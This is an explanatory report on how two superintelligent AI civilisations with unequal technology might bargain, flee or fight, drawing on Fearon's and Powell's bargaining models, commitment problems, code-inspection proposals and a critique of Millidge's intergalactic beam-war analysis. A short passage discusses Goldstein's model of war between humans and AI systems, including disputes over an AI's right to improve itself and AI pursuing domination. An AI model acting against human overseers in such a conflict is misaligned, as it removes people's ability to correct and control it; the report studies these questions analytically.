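# Conflict between superintelligent agents with unequal technology: when the weaker would flee and when the stronger would attack

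## The two parties and their choices

A superintelligence is an agent, probably an artificial one, that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Two such agents, or two civilisations that such agents run, may come to want the same planet, star or galaxy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analysed a war between two galaxies with equal technology and concluded that a well-prepared defender would usually hold out. The outcome is much less clear when one side is far ahead. The weaker side might do best to give in, fight, threaten or leave, and the stronger side might or might not gain by attacking.

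Suppose an AI that began on one planet has spent three centuries building industry around its home star. Its telescopes then detect the waste heat of a second superintelligence, forty light years away, which has surrounded several hundred stars with solar collectors. The neighbour's ships travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light, while the first AI's fastest probe travels at one-tenth. If the first AI sends a greeting, it will wait eighty years for a reply. Any ships the neighbour launches on receiving the greeting would arrive after about eighty-four years, so the first AI would have about four years between reading the reply and finding out whether it was honest.

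### Three kinds of inequality

The neighbour in this case has better technology, more matter and energy, and an earlier start. These advantages often come together, because a civilisation that begins early has had longer to invent and expand. Each affects a contest differently, though, and a party can have one without the others.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) counts all useful information that a culture can pass on as technology, including techniques and institutions as well as machines. Such information can leak to a weaker party, which might capture a probe, work out its design and build its own. Matter and energy cannot be copied in this way, so once one party has enclosed a star, the other cannot use it.

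An earlier start helps mainly by giving a party more time to grow. If two parties both double their industry every year and one began five years sooner, its industry is 2⁵ = 32 times larger for as long as both keep doubling. If each has its own solar system, the ratio falls towards one as they run out of room. If they share a solar system, the early party will hold about 97 per cent of it when the free material runs out, and may keep that share permanently.

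One party can have the earlier start and more energy while the other has better technology. Suppose a very old civilisation holds a thousand stars but stopped looking for better methods long ago, because the ones it had were good enough. A new superintelligence arose at a nearby star three hundred years ago and has since overtaken it in every branch of engineering. The old civilisation still has a thousand times the energy, but the newcomer has faster ships and more accurate weapons. The newcomer would win a fight between forces of equal size but could still lose the war, because the old civilisation can replace its losses much faster.

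In this report, the stronger party is the one with better technology, regardless of what each party owns. The newcomer is therefore the stronger party, even though it is much poorer than the other, weaker party. The technology gap is how far one side's usable techniques exceed the other's.

A technology gap may close by itself even if a resource gap remains. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, it will eventually yield every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A party with all of these capabilities is technologically mature and has nothing of practical importance left to invent. Two mature parties have no technology gap between them, though one may still own a thousand stars and the other only one. Bostrom allows that the conjecture may be false, since some capabilities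 might stay out of reach however much effort goes into them. In a conflict, the condition that work continues is probably more doubtful, because a stronger party that can conquer its rival or shut down its laboratories can keep the gap open.

### What each side can do

The weaker party has six broad options:

- It can submit, handing over what the stronger party demands in the hope of keeping something, if only its existence.
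- It can resist, spending on defence until conquest costs more than the prize is worth. It does not have to be able to win.
- It can threaten to retaliate, or to destroy whatever the attacker came for.
- It can hide, by keeping its machinery cold and dark or by moving it away from the places where a rival would look.
- It can flee with part of what it has and abandon the rest.
- It can strike first, before the stronger party is ready.

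Some of these options conflict. The weaker party must make a threat known for it to work, but must keep a hiding place secret. A party that submits may have to give up the launchers it would later need to flee, and a fleet that has left can no longer defend the home system. Other options combine well. If ships that fled early and hid carried weapons, those who stayed behind could threaten retaliation even after losing everything at home.

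The stronger party can take what it wants by force, or it can bargain for a share. It can contain its rival by leaving it alive at home but destroying any ship that departs and any weapon that looks dangerous. It can also ignore the rival, which takes even less effort, at least at first. If the weaker party flees, the stronger can let it go, which saves the energy of pursuit but leaves a fugitive that might one day return. Of these five options, taking by force needs the most explanation, because political scientists commonly view war as a failure of bargaining in which both sides use up resources they could have divided.

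Each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. In the opening case, if the neighbour would have ignored the first AI, fleeing gives up its home system for no benefit. If the neighbour would try to contain it, the first AI does best to leave before the neighbour notices it. The first AI has to choose with very little evidence about which is true, and some ways of getting more, such as sending a greeting, also reveal its position.

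### Measuring an advantage

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they use. A Kardashev III civilisation uses the energy of its whole galaxy, roughly 10³⁷ watts for the Milky Way, or tens of billions of times the output of the Sun. The scale measures only resources, so a civilisation could fill a galaxy while its defences were still improving, and a technologically mature one might choose to use only one star.

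Discussions of galactic war tend to treat the two ideas as one. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who retold Millidge's analysis for a general audience, describes Kardashev III civilisations as having nothing useful left to invent, so any two that fit his description have equal technology by definition. Millidge makes an exception for a young Kardashev III civilisation, which a surprise attack could destroy with few resources, so in his account too a civilisation can be large without being ready for an attack.

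The stronger party may also lack a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* uses that term for a position of superiority that would let an agent achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has one depends on its opposition, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may require safety from every present and future attack as well as the power to destroy. A party that could destroy its rival might therefore still lack a decisive strategic advantage if the rival's surviving weapons could destroy it in return. An agent might also have such an advantage on its home planet but not against a rival forty light years away.

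The offence-defence balance is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard illustration in which a state needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender with $1 million, a balance of 3:1. At that ratio, a defender with the same total resources as its attacker is safe if it spends a little over a third of them on defence, even if the attacker spends everything. If the attacker has ten times the defender's resources, it can win even if the defender spends everything on defence.

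The calculation works only if the ratio stays fixed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it often does not. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because an attacker can walk around the end. So if both sides double their spending, the defender may gain more than the attacker. The balance is also specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of opponents. Garfinkel and Dafoe write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's.

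That notation helps separate three ways the parties can be unequal. Extra resources let a party choose a larger A or D. Better technology changes F itself, so the same spending achieves more. An earlier start affects how much each side can build before the attack. If a balance is worked out for two equal parties, there is no reason to expect the same value of F when one side's weapons are a thousand years ahead.

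Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the benefit of moving first as separate from the offense-defense balance. This distinction matters particularly for a weaker party, which might be hard to conquer while it is alert but easy to destroy while it is not.

### Four settings

Nothing known travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A party sees its rival as it was when the light left it, and a beam fired at that image takes just as long to arrive. By then, the information used to aim the beam is out of date by twice the one-way signal delay.

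| Setting | Typical distance | One-way signal | Age of aim when a beam lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 20,000 km (halfway round the Earth) | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| One solar system | 55 to 400 million km (Earth to Mars) | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| One galaxy | 4.2 light years (Sun to nearest star) to about 100,000 (across the Milky Way) | 4.2 to 100,000 years | 8.4 to 200,000 years |
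| Separate galaxies | 2.5 million light years (Milky Way to Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

Distance protects neither party if both are on the same planet. NASA describes the signal delay near Earth as almost negligible, and a third party's attack on the planet would endanger both. As Wiblin points out about humanity, an enemy targeting a species that lives on a single planet can predict the planet's path billions of years ahead.

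Within a solar system, the delay is minutes or hours. The Mars distances in the table come from NASA and cover only the inner solar system. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, so its controllers now wait two days for a reply. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, according to Andrew Paul's *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*. That is more than 1,500 times as far as Voyager 1 has travelled in 49 years.

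Gravity holds Andromeda and the Milky Way together in the Local Group, a collection of 55 galaxies, while the expansion of space carries other groups away. Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth today can reach only places now within 16.5 billion light years, and that in about 150 billion years signals will no longer be able to pass between groups. These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it does, parties in different groups can fight each other only for a limited time, and parties far enough apart can never fight.

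More distance does not always mean more safety. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg expected war to be likely at some scales and unlikely at others. Lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous in Earth orbit because everything is close. A target on Mars has months to move out of a missile's way. But a civilisation that learns to travel well between the stars can easily reach each solar system, and the danger there may return. At the largest scales, Sandberg thought defence would win because everything is drifting apart.

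Whether a neighbourhood is small or large depends on how fast a party can travel as well as on distance. A ship at nine-tenths of the speed of light reaches Proxima Centauri in under five years, while one at a hundredth of the speed of light takes about 420 years. When technology is unequal, the neighbourhood may therefore be small for the stronger party and large for the weaker one, even though the distance between them is the same.

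### What the agents are like

Both agents pursue their goals competently. Each weighs an action's likely gains and losses against what the same resources could achieve elsewhere, and neither attacks out of rage or surrenders out of panic. They can still be wrong about each other, because even intelligent agents face signal delays and rivals who hide things. Both are also assumed to be bound by the physics that humans know, with no wormholes or faster-than-light travel. This last assumption is riskier when the parties are unequal, because the stronger may have discovered something that the weaker has not.

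Two further assumptions simplify the reasoning but may well be false. The first is that each party acts as a single unit. Millidge explicitly assumes this, supposing a civilisation whose constant error correction keeps its parts' aims from drifting apart. The assumption seems reasonable on one planet. Across a galaxy, however, an order may take a hundred thousand years to arrive, and the local commander will know things that the sender did not. If the parts disagree, one of them might attack without permission, or refuse to honour a surrender that another part agreed to. A weaker party could also find allies inside the stronger one.

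The other assumption is that each party cares only about resources. Such an agent is fairly predictable because it attacks only when it expects to gain more resources than it would use up. Sandberg's counterexample is a radically negative utilitarian civilisation, which puts preventing suffering above everything else. It might try to take its neighbours' resources because it believed they were causing pain, even if it lost resources by doing so. Wiblin replies to cases like this that if a civilisation wants another to stop doing something, negotiation or trade would probably take fewer resources than attacking. That seems right when the objection is to one practice and the other side can be made to keep its word, but it doesn't help a weaker party whose neighbour objects to its existence.

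## Bargaining when one side would win

If two rivals could foresee how a war between them would end, they could divide the prize accordingly and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this point to ask why states fight at all. His model assumes only two parties that weigh gains against losses, so it fits superintelligent agents at least as well as governments.

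### Fearon's model

Two parties, A and B, both want a prize of size 1. A peaceful division gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, the war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, both measured as fractions of the prize.

A party's fallback is what it expects to get without an agreement. When the only alternative is war, A's fallback is p − a and B's is 1 − p − b. A prefers a division that gives it x to war if x > p − a. B prefers the same division to war if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which means x < p + b. So any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. These divisions are the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, and p affects only its position.

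Fearon gives the example of two players who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Each expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. It also assumes that the parties can divide the prize, or that one can compensate the other in some other way. Finally, it assumes that neither party prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. Fearon thought this last assumption plausible for political leaders, who usually want to keep their territory and power, but it is less safe for an artificial agent. If an agent's goal requires at least half the energy of a galaxy, a 3 per cent share is useless to it, and it might rationally take a small chance of winning everything.

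### Equal and unequal parties

The table compares two equal parties with a pair in which A is far stronger. The costs are lower in the unequal case on the assumption that a one-sided war is short and does little damage.

| | Equal parties | Unequal parties |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Cost of war to each side | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A's fallback | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| B's fallback | 0.4 | 0.01 |
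| A's share in the bargaining range | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| B's share in the bargaining range | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

In the unequal case, A expects 0.97 from a war, since it has a 98 per cent chance of winning the whole prize and would lose 0.01 by fighting. Fearon argues that an attacker's expected gain, which people often use to explain wars, is not enough to cause one, because A could do better still by demanding 0.98 and not fighting. B would agree, since the remaining 0.02 is twice what it expects from a war. Inequality therefore greatly reduces B's share but does not by itself cause a war.

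How the parties split the range depends on who can make the last offer. In one version of the model, A takes whatever it likes and B can only accept or fight. If A knows B's costs, it takes 0.99, which leaves B no better off than if it had fought. If B could make the last offer, it would keep 0.03. The extra 0.02 is a small loss for A but triples B's share, and in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars it amounts to two billion stars.

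If A's chance of winning rises to 0.995 and the costs stay the same, B's fallback falls to 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005. B would now rather hand over the entire prize than fight, so "peace" can mean complete surrender. This happens whenever B's cost of fighting, b, is greater than its chance of winning, 1 − p.

The harm B suffers by surrendering depends on what the prize includes. If the dispute is over an empty star between the two parties, B can give it up and carry on at home. If the prize is everything B owns, including the matter it runs on, a share of zero means B ceases to exist. B may then have nothing further to lose by fighting, which makes b close to zero, and it would fight unless it could keep at least half a per cent of the prize. A weaker party that could escape might demand more, because fleeing would leave it better off than fighting.

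Inequality does not close the bargaining range, but it may lower the costs of fighting, which would narrow the range. Suppose that A has to watch B permanently to make sure it keeps the deal, at a cost to A of 0.03. In the equal case, A now needs a share of at least 0.43, and B will still let it have up to 0.6. In the unequal case, A would need 1.00, so no deal can satisfy both. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a similar mechanism among states, in which a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate it.

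### Power and possession

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether equal power makes war less likely. Some hold that a balance of power restrains everyone's demands, while others hold that war is least likely when one side is predominant, since the strong need not fight and the weak would be foolish to. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) points out that as a party grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more, so the two effects on the likelihood of war oppose each other.

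To find out which effect is larger, Powell added the existing division of the prize to the model. He also makes this argument in his book *In the Shadow of Power*. Let q be the share that A already holds. A is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep q, that is, if p − a > q. B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − b > 1 − q. If the two agree about p and fighting is costly, they cannot both be dissatisfied. With complete information, the satisfied party offers the other just enough to prevent an attack, so war never occurs, whatever the balance of power.

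War becomes possible when each party is unsure how costly the other would find it. The satisfied party then chooses between a generous offer that the other is sure to accept and a smaller one that it might reject, and often takes some risk. Powell worked out the case in which each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be any value from zero to the value of the whole prize. If d is the difference between p and q, the probability of war is d − d² when d is at most one half and one quarter when d is larger.

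| A's chance of winning (p) | A's present share (q) | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 7 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 24 per cent |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 25 per cent |

In this model, the risk of war is lowest when each party's share of the prize matches its power. An overwhelmingly strong party that already holds nearly everything is as safe a neighbour as an equal with an equal share, but two evenly matched parties are in danger if one of them holds nine-tenths of the prize. The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumption about costs, but the general pattern holds under a wide range of assumptions. Powell suggests this is one reason statistical studies of real wars have disagreed about whether equality is safer, since they generally did not account for who already held what.

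Two superintelligences that have just met may well be badly mismatched in this sense, because each holds whatever it happened to reach first. For example, the old civilisation might have a thousand stars and its young, technically superior rival only one. If the newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of a tenth of all the stars at stake, it will want about 600 stars in exchange for peace. If the old civilisation knew these figures, it would do better to agree, even if it found the demand outrageous. By contrast, a party that took 97 per cent of a solar system because it started five years early, and would also have a 97 per cent chance of winning a war over it, has no reason to attack. Powell's model assumes that the chance of winning, p, stays fixed, so it leaves out the danger when one side is catching up or pulling ahead.

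### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon concluded that rational states fight mainly because they have private information they are unwilling to share, or because they cannot commit to a deal. He found a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, less convincing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, extends the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). The paper distinguishes conflict that is harmful by the agents' own standards from conflict that is harmful only by human standards. Very capable agents might fail to avoid the first kind and might not want to avoid the second.

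**Private information.** Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.98, but B has hidden weapons that reduce it to 0.90. B will not accept less than 0.09 and A will not offer more than 0.03, so they fight. A's expected payoff from fighting is 0.89, so both would have done better with a deal that gave A 0.90. An error of the same size does less harm between equals. If A thinks its chance is 0.5 when it is really 0.42, B wants at least 0.48 and A would offer as much as 0.6, so they can still reach a deal. A small mistake can therefore cause a war when the bargaining range is narrow.

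B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it has hidden weapons, because it would say the same if it had none. Fearon proves a version of this for statements that B loses nothing by making. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. B could show A the weapons, but then A might be able to destroy them.

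Fearon's historical example is Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It had repeatedly offered compromises, and Russia had refused them because it thought Japan too weak to fight. Japan could not explain why Russia was wrong without revealing how it planned to win, which might have ruined the plan.

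A commitment problem exists when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1, with 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B, and that A would win a war with probability 0.98 but lose 0.01 by fighting. If a new war would put the whole prize at stake again, A has no reason to start one, because it would expect to end up with 0.97 instead of the 0.98 it already has. But if A has secured its own share so well that only B's 0.02 would be at risk, it would expect to gain 0.0196 by attacking and lose only 0.01, so A would break the agreement. Whether a settlement lasts therefore depends partly on whether the weaker side can still threaten something the stronger side already owns.

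The concession may make the problem worse by shifting more power to the stronger side. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland, probably to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A weaker superintelligence would face a similar choice if its rival demanded its launchers or its laboratories. Fearon notes that this can cause war only if the concession shifts power in a large jump. If the parties can trade in small enough steps, they can adjust the terms as they go.

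In the later paper *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon argues that even accepting an offer can be dangerous, because it can reveal a willingness to accept a worse one. If A is free to revise its offers, B's acceptance of 3 per cent shows that it might also take 2. Fearon found that when bargainers cannot commit to their offers, their best option can be to fight for a long time without making serious proposals.

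**Indivisible prizes.** Some things lose their value when split, such as a throne or perhaps a uniquely placed star. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other in another form. He also mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In his 2006 article, Powell argues that a lottery giving each side the same chance it would have in a war is better for both, since they avoid the damage of fighting. The same reasoning applies to agents that like to gamble. But the loser may not accept the result. If A loses a draw in which it had a 98 per cent chance, it can attack anyway and will probably win. B would then have to win both the draw and the war, with a 2 per cent chance each time, so its overall chance is 0.04 per cent. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really another commitment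 problem.

**Miscoordination.** Two parties might each commit to a demand before hearing what the other has done. If equal parties both refuse to accept less than 0.55 of the total, their demands add up to 1.1 and they fight, though either demand would have succeeded alone. Unequal parties that commit to 0.985 and 0.025 can end up fighting for the same reason. Distance makes this more likely, because a message between stars forty light years apart takes at least forty years to arrive, and both parties can commit in the meantime.

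War can break out even when neither party has reasoned badly. Private information and commitment problems can cause it in equilibrium, where each party's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* that a full list of causes must also include rational play outside equilibrium, where each agent responds sensibly to expectations that turn out to be wrong.

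**Fighting that is not costly.** The bargaining range exists only if a + b is greater than zero. Fearon sets aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, but an artificial agent might have such a preference, or might value its rival's destruction. If fighting were worth a net 0.05 to A, apart from the prize, a would be −0.05, and if b were 0.01, no division would satisfy both sides. In the equal case, where B's cost is 0.1, the same preference would still leave room for a deal. An agent might also see a benefit in war because it wants to test its weapons or impress other civilisations that could be watching.

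### Humans, ants and superintelligences

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects them to struggle to make credible commitments, because AI systems may improve quickly. A dispute over an AI's right to improve itself is especially hard to settle, since even a partial right gives the AI more power in the next dispute. The same difficulty would arise if a stronger superintelligence demanded that its rival stop its research.

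Goldstein also worries that the two sides would struggle to limit a war once it began. He describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by showing restraint if it expects the other to do the same. Human enemies have often settled on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect.

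Even if two superintelligences both have home stars, a large technology gap could leave the weaker one unable to reach the stronger one's star. The stronger would then gain little from a promise not to attack each other's home star.

Goldstein excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. He compares them to people who step on anthills, and says such cases leave nothing for a strategic model to explain, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. One reader of his online post made the related objection that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is only a small part of the ants' survival problem.

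The comparison with ants seriously challenges any bargaining account of unequal conflict. In Fearon's model, as p approaches 1 and both sides' costs approach zero, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point at which A takes everything. However, ants get no share of a building site both because they cannot do the builders any significant harm and because they cannot understand or make an offer. A weaker superintelligence could understand an offer, so whether it is in the ants' position depends on whether it can harm its rival or provide something the rival could not take.

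### What more intelligence would change

On an optimistic view, sufficiently rational agents would never fight, because they would agree on the likely outcome of a war and divide the resources accordingly. Greater intelligence would certainly remove some causes of war. Fearon thinks many disagreements between human governments arise because the world is too complicated for their analysts, and two superintelligences with the same evidence should make far fewer such mistakes. They should also learn more from each other's behaviour. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger than expected, but a superintelligence would at least consider that explanation.

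Private information comes from having different evidence, and a more intelligent agent may be better at hiding things as well as finding them. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that agents could avoid some conflicts if they were good enough at making credible commitments and disclosing what they know. Neither ability solves miscoordination or removes a preference for conflict. The group also says that developing these abilities may run into basic limits of computation, and that adopting them could be risky for an agent early in a competition between several AIs.

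### Reading each other's code

An artificial agent might be able to show a rival exactly how it makes decisions, which a government cannot do. Suppose each side hands its decision to a program that can first read the other side's program. If both submit a program that keeps the peace when the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise, there is peace. Neither side gains by substituting a more aggressive program, because the other side's program would detect the change and attack. This works only if war would leave each side worse off than peace.

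According to Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, earlier research showed how such programs could produce cooperation between agents with complete information, but neglected private information. Their work also lets agents make disclosure conditional. B could agree to reveal its hidden weapons only to a program that would use the information to set a fair division and could not use it to plan an attack.

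B would still have to know that the program it examined was the one controlling A's forces. A could show B a harmless copy and run something else. If the parties are forty light years apart, B would have to rely on A's transmissions to learn about A's computers. A stronger party might also write code whose consequences a weaker one could not foresee. It could supply a proof that the code was safe, and checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. But the proof would apply only to the code B had seen, and only if B understood physics well enough to describe what A's machines could do.

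Unequal ability to inspect makes the problem worse. A might be able to inspect B thoroughly enough to believe B's promise to disarm, but B could not inspect A well enough to believe A's promise to leave it alone afterwards. A's promise matters more, because A will have the better opportunity to break the agreement.

The stronger agent, A, could instead make its promise credible by giving up some of its advantage. Fearon observes that a rising state may benefit from transferring some of the sources of its new strength to a worried rival, since this can prevent an attack. A could give B weapon designs that would let B punish a broken promise. A would have reason to do this only if it valued the agreement more than the technological lead it gave up.

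### Simulated war and merger

Another proposal is for the parties to simulate the war, or fight a real one in a small region, and agree to be bound by the result. If the simulation is accurate, each side has the same chance of winning as in a full war, without the destruction. The result would also take account of each side's hidden weapons, which a division based on guesswork would not.

To run the simulation, however, both parties must reveal those weapons. B's hidden ships may be useful only while A does not know where they are, and B might copy any design that A revealed. In principle, cryptographic methods let two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. They do not guarantee that the inputs are true, and B would have to trust that A could not break the encryption. B might not even be able to judge whether the simulation was fair, because A could know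 of physical effects that B had never discovered. A small real war needs no simulator, but it still reveals weapons, and its result may be a poor guide to a larger war. Under any of these arrangements, the loser would also need a reason to accept the outcome.

A more modest approach is to reduce the damage if bargaining fails. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers changes to how agents bargain that would leave none of them worse off. It describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain assumptions the agenda aims to relax, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. That guarantee would be valuable to two equal parties that could each tolerate the other's terms, but much less valuable to a weaker party if full concession means its destruction.

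The parties could also replace themselves with a single agent that pursues both their goals, weighted to reflect their bargaining power. This would leave no second party to break the agreement. If U and V measure how well an outcome serves A's and B's goals, the merged agent might maximise wU + (1 − w)V, where w is the weight on A's goal.

Choosing w, the weight on A's goal, is hard when the parties are unequal, because B's share also depends on how each goal values additional stars. Suppose w is 0.98 and each goal benefits equally from every additional star. The merged agent would get 0.98 units of value from giving a star to A's goal and 0.02 from giving it to B's, so it would give every star to A's goal and B would receive nothing. If each goal instead had diminishing returns, with value rising as the logarithm of its share, the merged agent would give A's goal 98 per cent of the stars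 and B's 2 per cent. B would therefore have to negotiate over the exact form of the combined goal or insist on a fixed minimum share. A would also have a reason to misdescribe its own goal if that would get it a larger share.

Someone also has to build the merged agent. If A builds it because A has better engineers, then before B gives up its own forces, it must check a machine it may be unable to understand. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that the developers of AI systems should deal with the risk of conflict in advance, by building either compatible systems or one joint system. He argues that they cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs. Two superintelligences that arose around different stars could not have planned together in this way, so they would have to design a joint agent when one could already conquer the other.

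## War between equally advanced galaxies

How much each party can demand in a bargain depends on how a war between them would go. In an analysis published in November 2025, Millidge considers a war in which a civilisation filling Andromeda attacks one filling the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender. Some of his figures are wrong, one by a factor of more than ten thousand, so it matters whether his conclusion depends on them.

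Millidge assumes that the two galaxies have the same mass and energy, to within a factor of ten. Both civilisations are technologically mature, and neither can break the known laws of physics. The defender has long expected an attack and has arranged its galaxy accordingly. Millidge leaves out negotiation, alliances, spying and attempts to corrupt the other side's software.

The last omission may be important. Sandberg told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worries less about explosions than about computer viruses and persuasive ideas. He sees a trade-off between information and energy. An attacker that knows exactly where its target is can use a narrow laser, while one that knows less has to destroy the whole surrounding area. This trade-off explains much of the difference between Millidge's three weapons.

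### Beams

A mature civilisation can surround a star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light, and use the power to drive lasers. If the lasers fire exactly in step, they form a phased array and act as one very wide laser. The beam travels at the speed of light, so the defender can't detect it before it hits. Building the array doesn't necessarily reveal a plan to attack, since the same equipment can send power between stars in peacetime.

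Millidge supposes that a civilisation focuses the energy of many stars on one place, delivering 10³⁵ watts, about 1 per cent of a galaxy's output. He says this would vaporise the Earth in ten microseconds, which Wiblin repeats as "a few microseconds". Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so at 10³⁵ watts it would take about two milliseconds, though the longer time makes no military difference.

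The error in the width of the laser is more serious. All light spreads out as it travels, and a narrow emitter makes it spread faster. Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search*, look for laser messages from nearby galaxies and give the width of the spot as

s = 2Lλ/d,

where L is the distance, λ the wavelength and d the width of the emitter. Millidge wants a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. For a 300-kilometre spot at 2.5 million light years, with a wavelength of one micrometre, d comes to 1.6 × 10¹¹ metres, slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A similar formula for circular emitters in *A Proposed Method for a Photon-Counting Laser Coherence Detection System* (2019) gives 1.9 × 10¹¹ metres. Millidge allows only thousands of kilometres. He gets the same physics right elsewhere, when he says that a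 telescope able to see one-kilometre details in Andromeda would have to be about a hundred times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

An emitter 1,000 kilometres wide would spread its beam to a width of 47 million kilometres. If enough such emitters together still delivered 10³⁵ watts, the tiny fraction that hit the Earth would destroy it in about eight hours. The light of a single Sun-like star, sent through one such emitter, would be about 160 times as bright at the target as sunlight is on Earth.

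A mature civilisation might also be able to build the wider emitter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a Dyson sphere made from Mercury, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that would be 116 million kilometres across. Used as a single laser array, it could focus a beam to about 400 kilometres at Andromeda's distance. The hard part would be keeping all the lasers in step to within a fraction of a micrometre.

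An anonymous critique of Millidge, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies the error but overcorrects by calling for an emitter 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres wide, which would focus the beam to about half a kilometre or less. The critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take up to 100,000 years. This delay rules out quick changes of target, but not the opening attack Millidge describes, in which the firing is planned long in advance.

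Millidge thinks about 99.9 per cent of the beam's power would arrive. The space between the galaxies absorbs almost nothing at these wavelengths. Dust inside the galaxies would absorb more, but not enough to save the target. By Thomas and colleagues' figures, dust in the Milky Way would absorb about 15 per cent of visible light from Andromeda, and a laser deep inside Andromeda could lose over a third of its power before the beam left that galaxy.

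Aiming is a much bigger problem for the attacker, because its information will be five million years old when the beam lands. To hit a planet with a 300-kilometre beam, the attacker would have to know the planet's average velocity over that time to within two billionths of a metre per second. A beam 47 million kilometres wide allows an error of 0.3 millimetres per second, so the wider, weaker beam is the more practical weapon against planets and Dyson spheres.

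A target that can steer is harder to hit. Suppose a habitat makes a small, random change in velocity just after the light that the attacker sees has left it. The attacker knows only that the habitat is within a certain distance of its expected position, and could try to light up that whole area at once.

| Change in speed | Distance off course after 5 million years | Brightness if 10³⁵ watts covers the whole area |
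|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 0.017 light years | 900 times sunlight on Earth |
| 10 metres per second | 0.17 light years | 9 times sunlight |
| 100 metres per second | 1.7 light years | a tenth of sunlight |
| 1 kilometre per second | 17 light years | a thousandth of sunlight |

Very small movements would therefore not save a habitat from a beam this powerful, but changing its velocity by 100 metres per second would, and even present-day rockets can do that. The attacker would also be using 1 per cent of its galaxy's power on one habitat out of billions.

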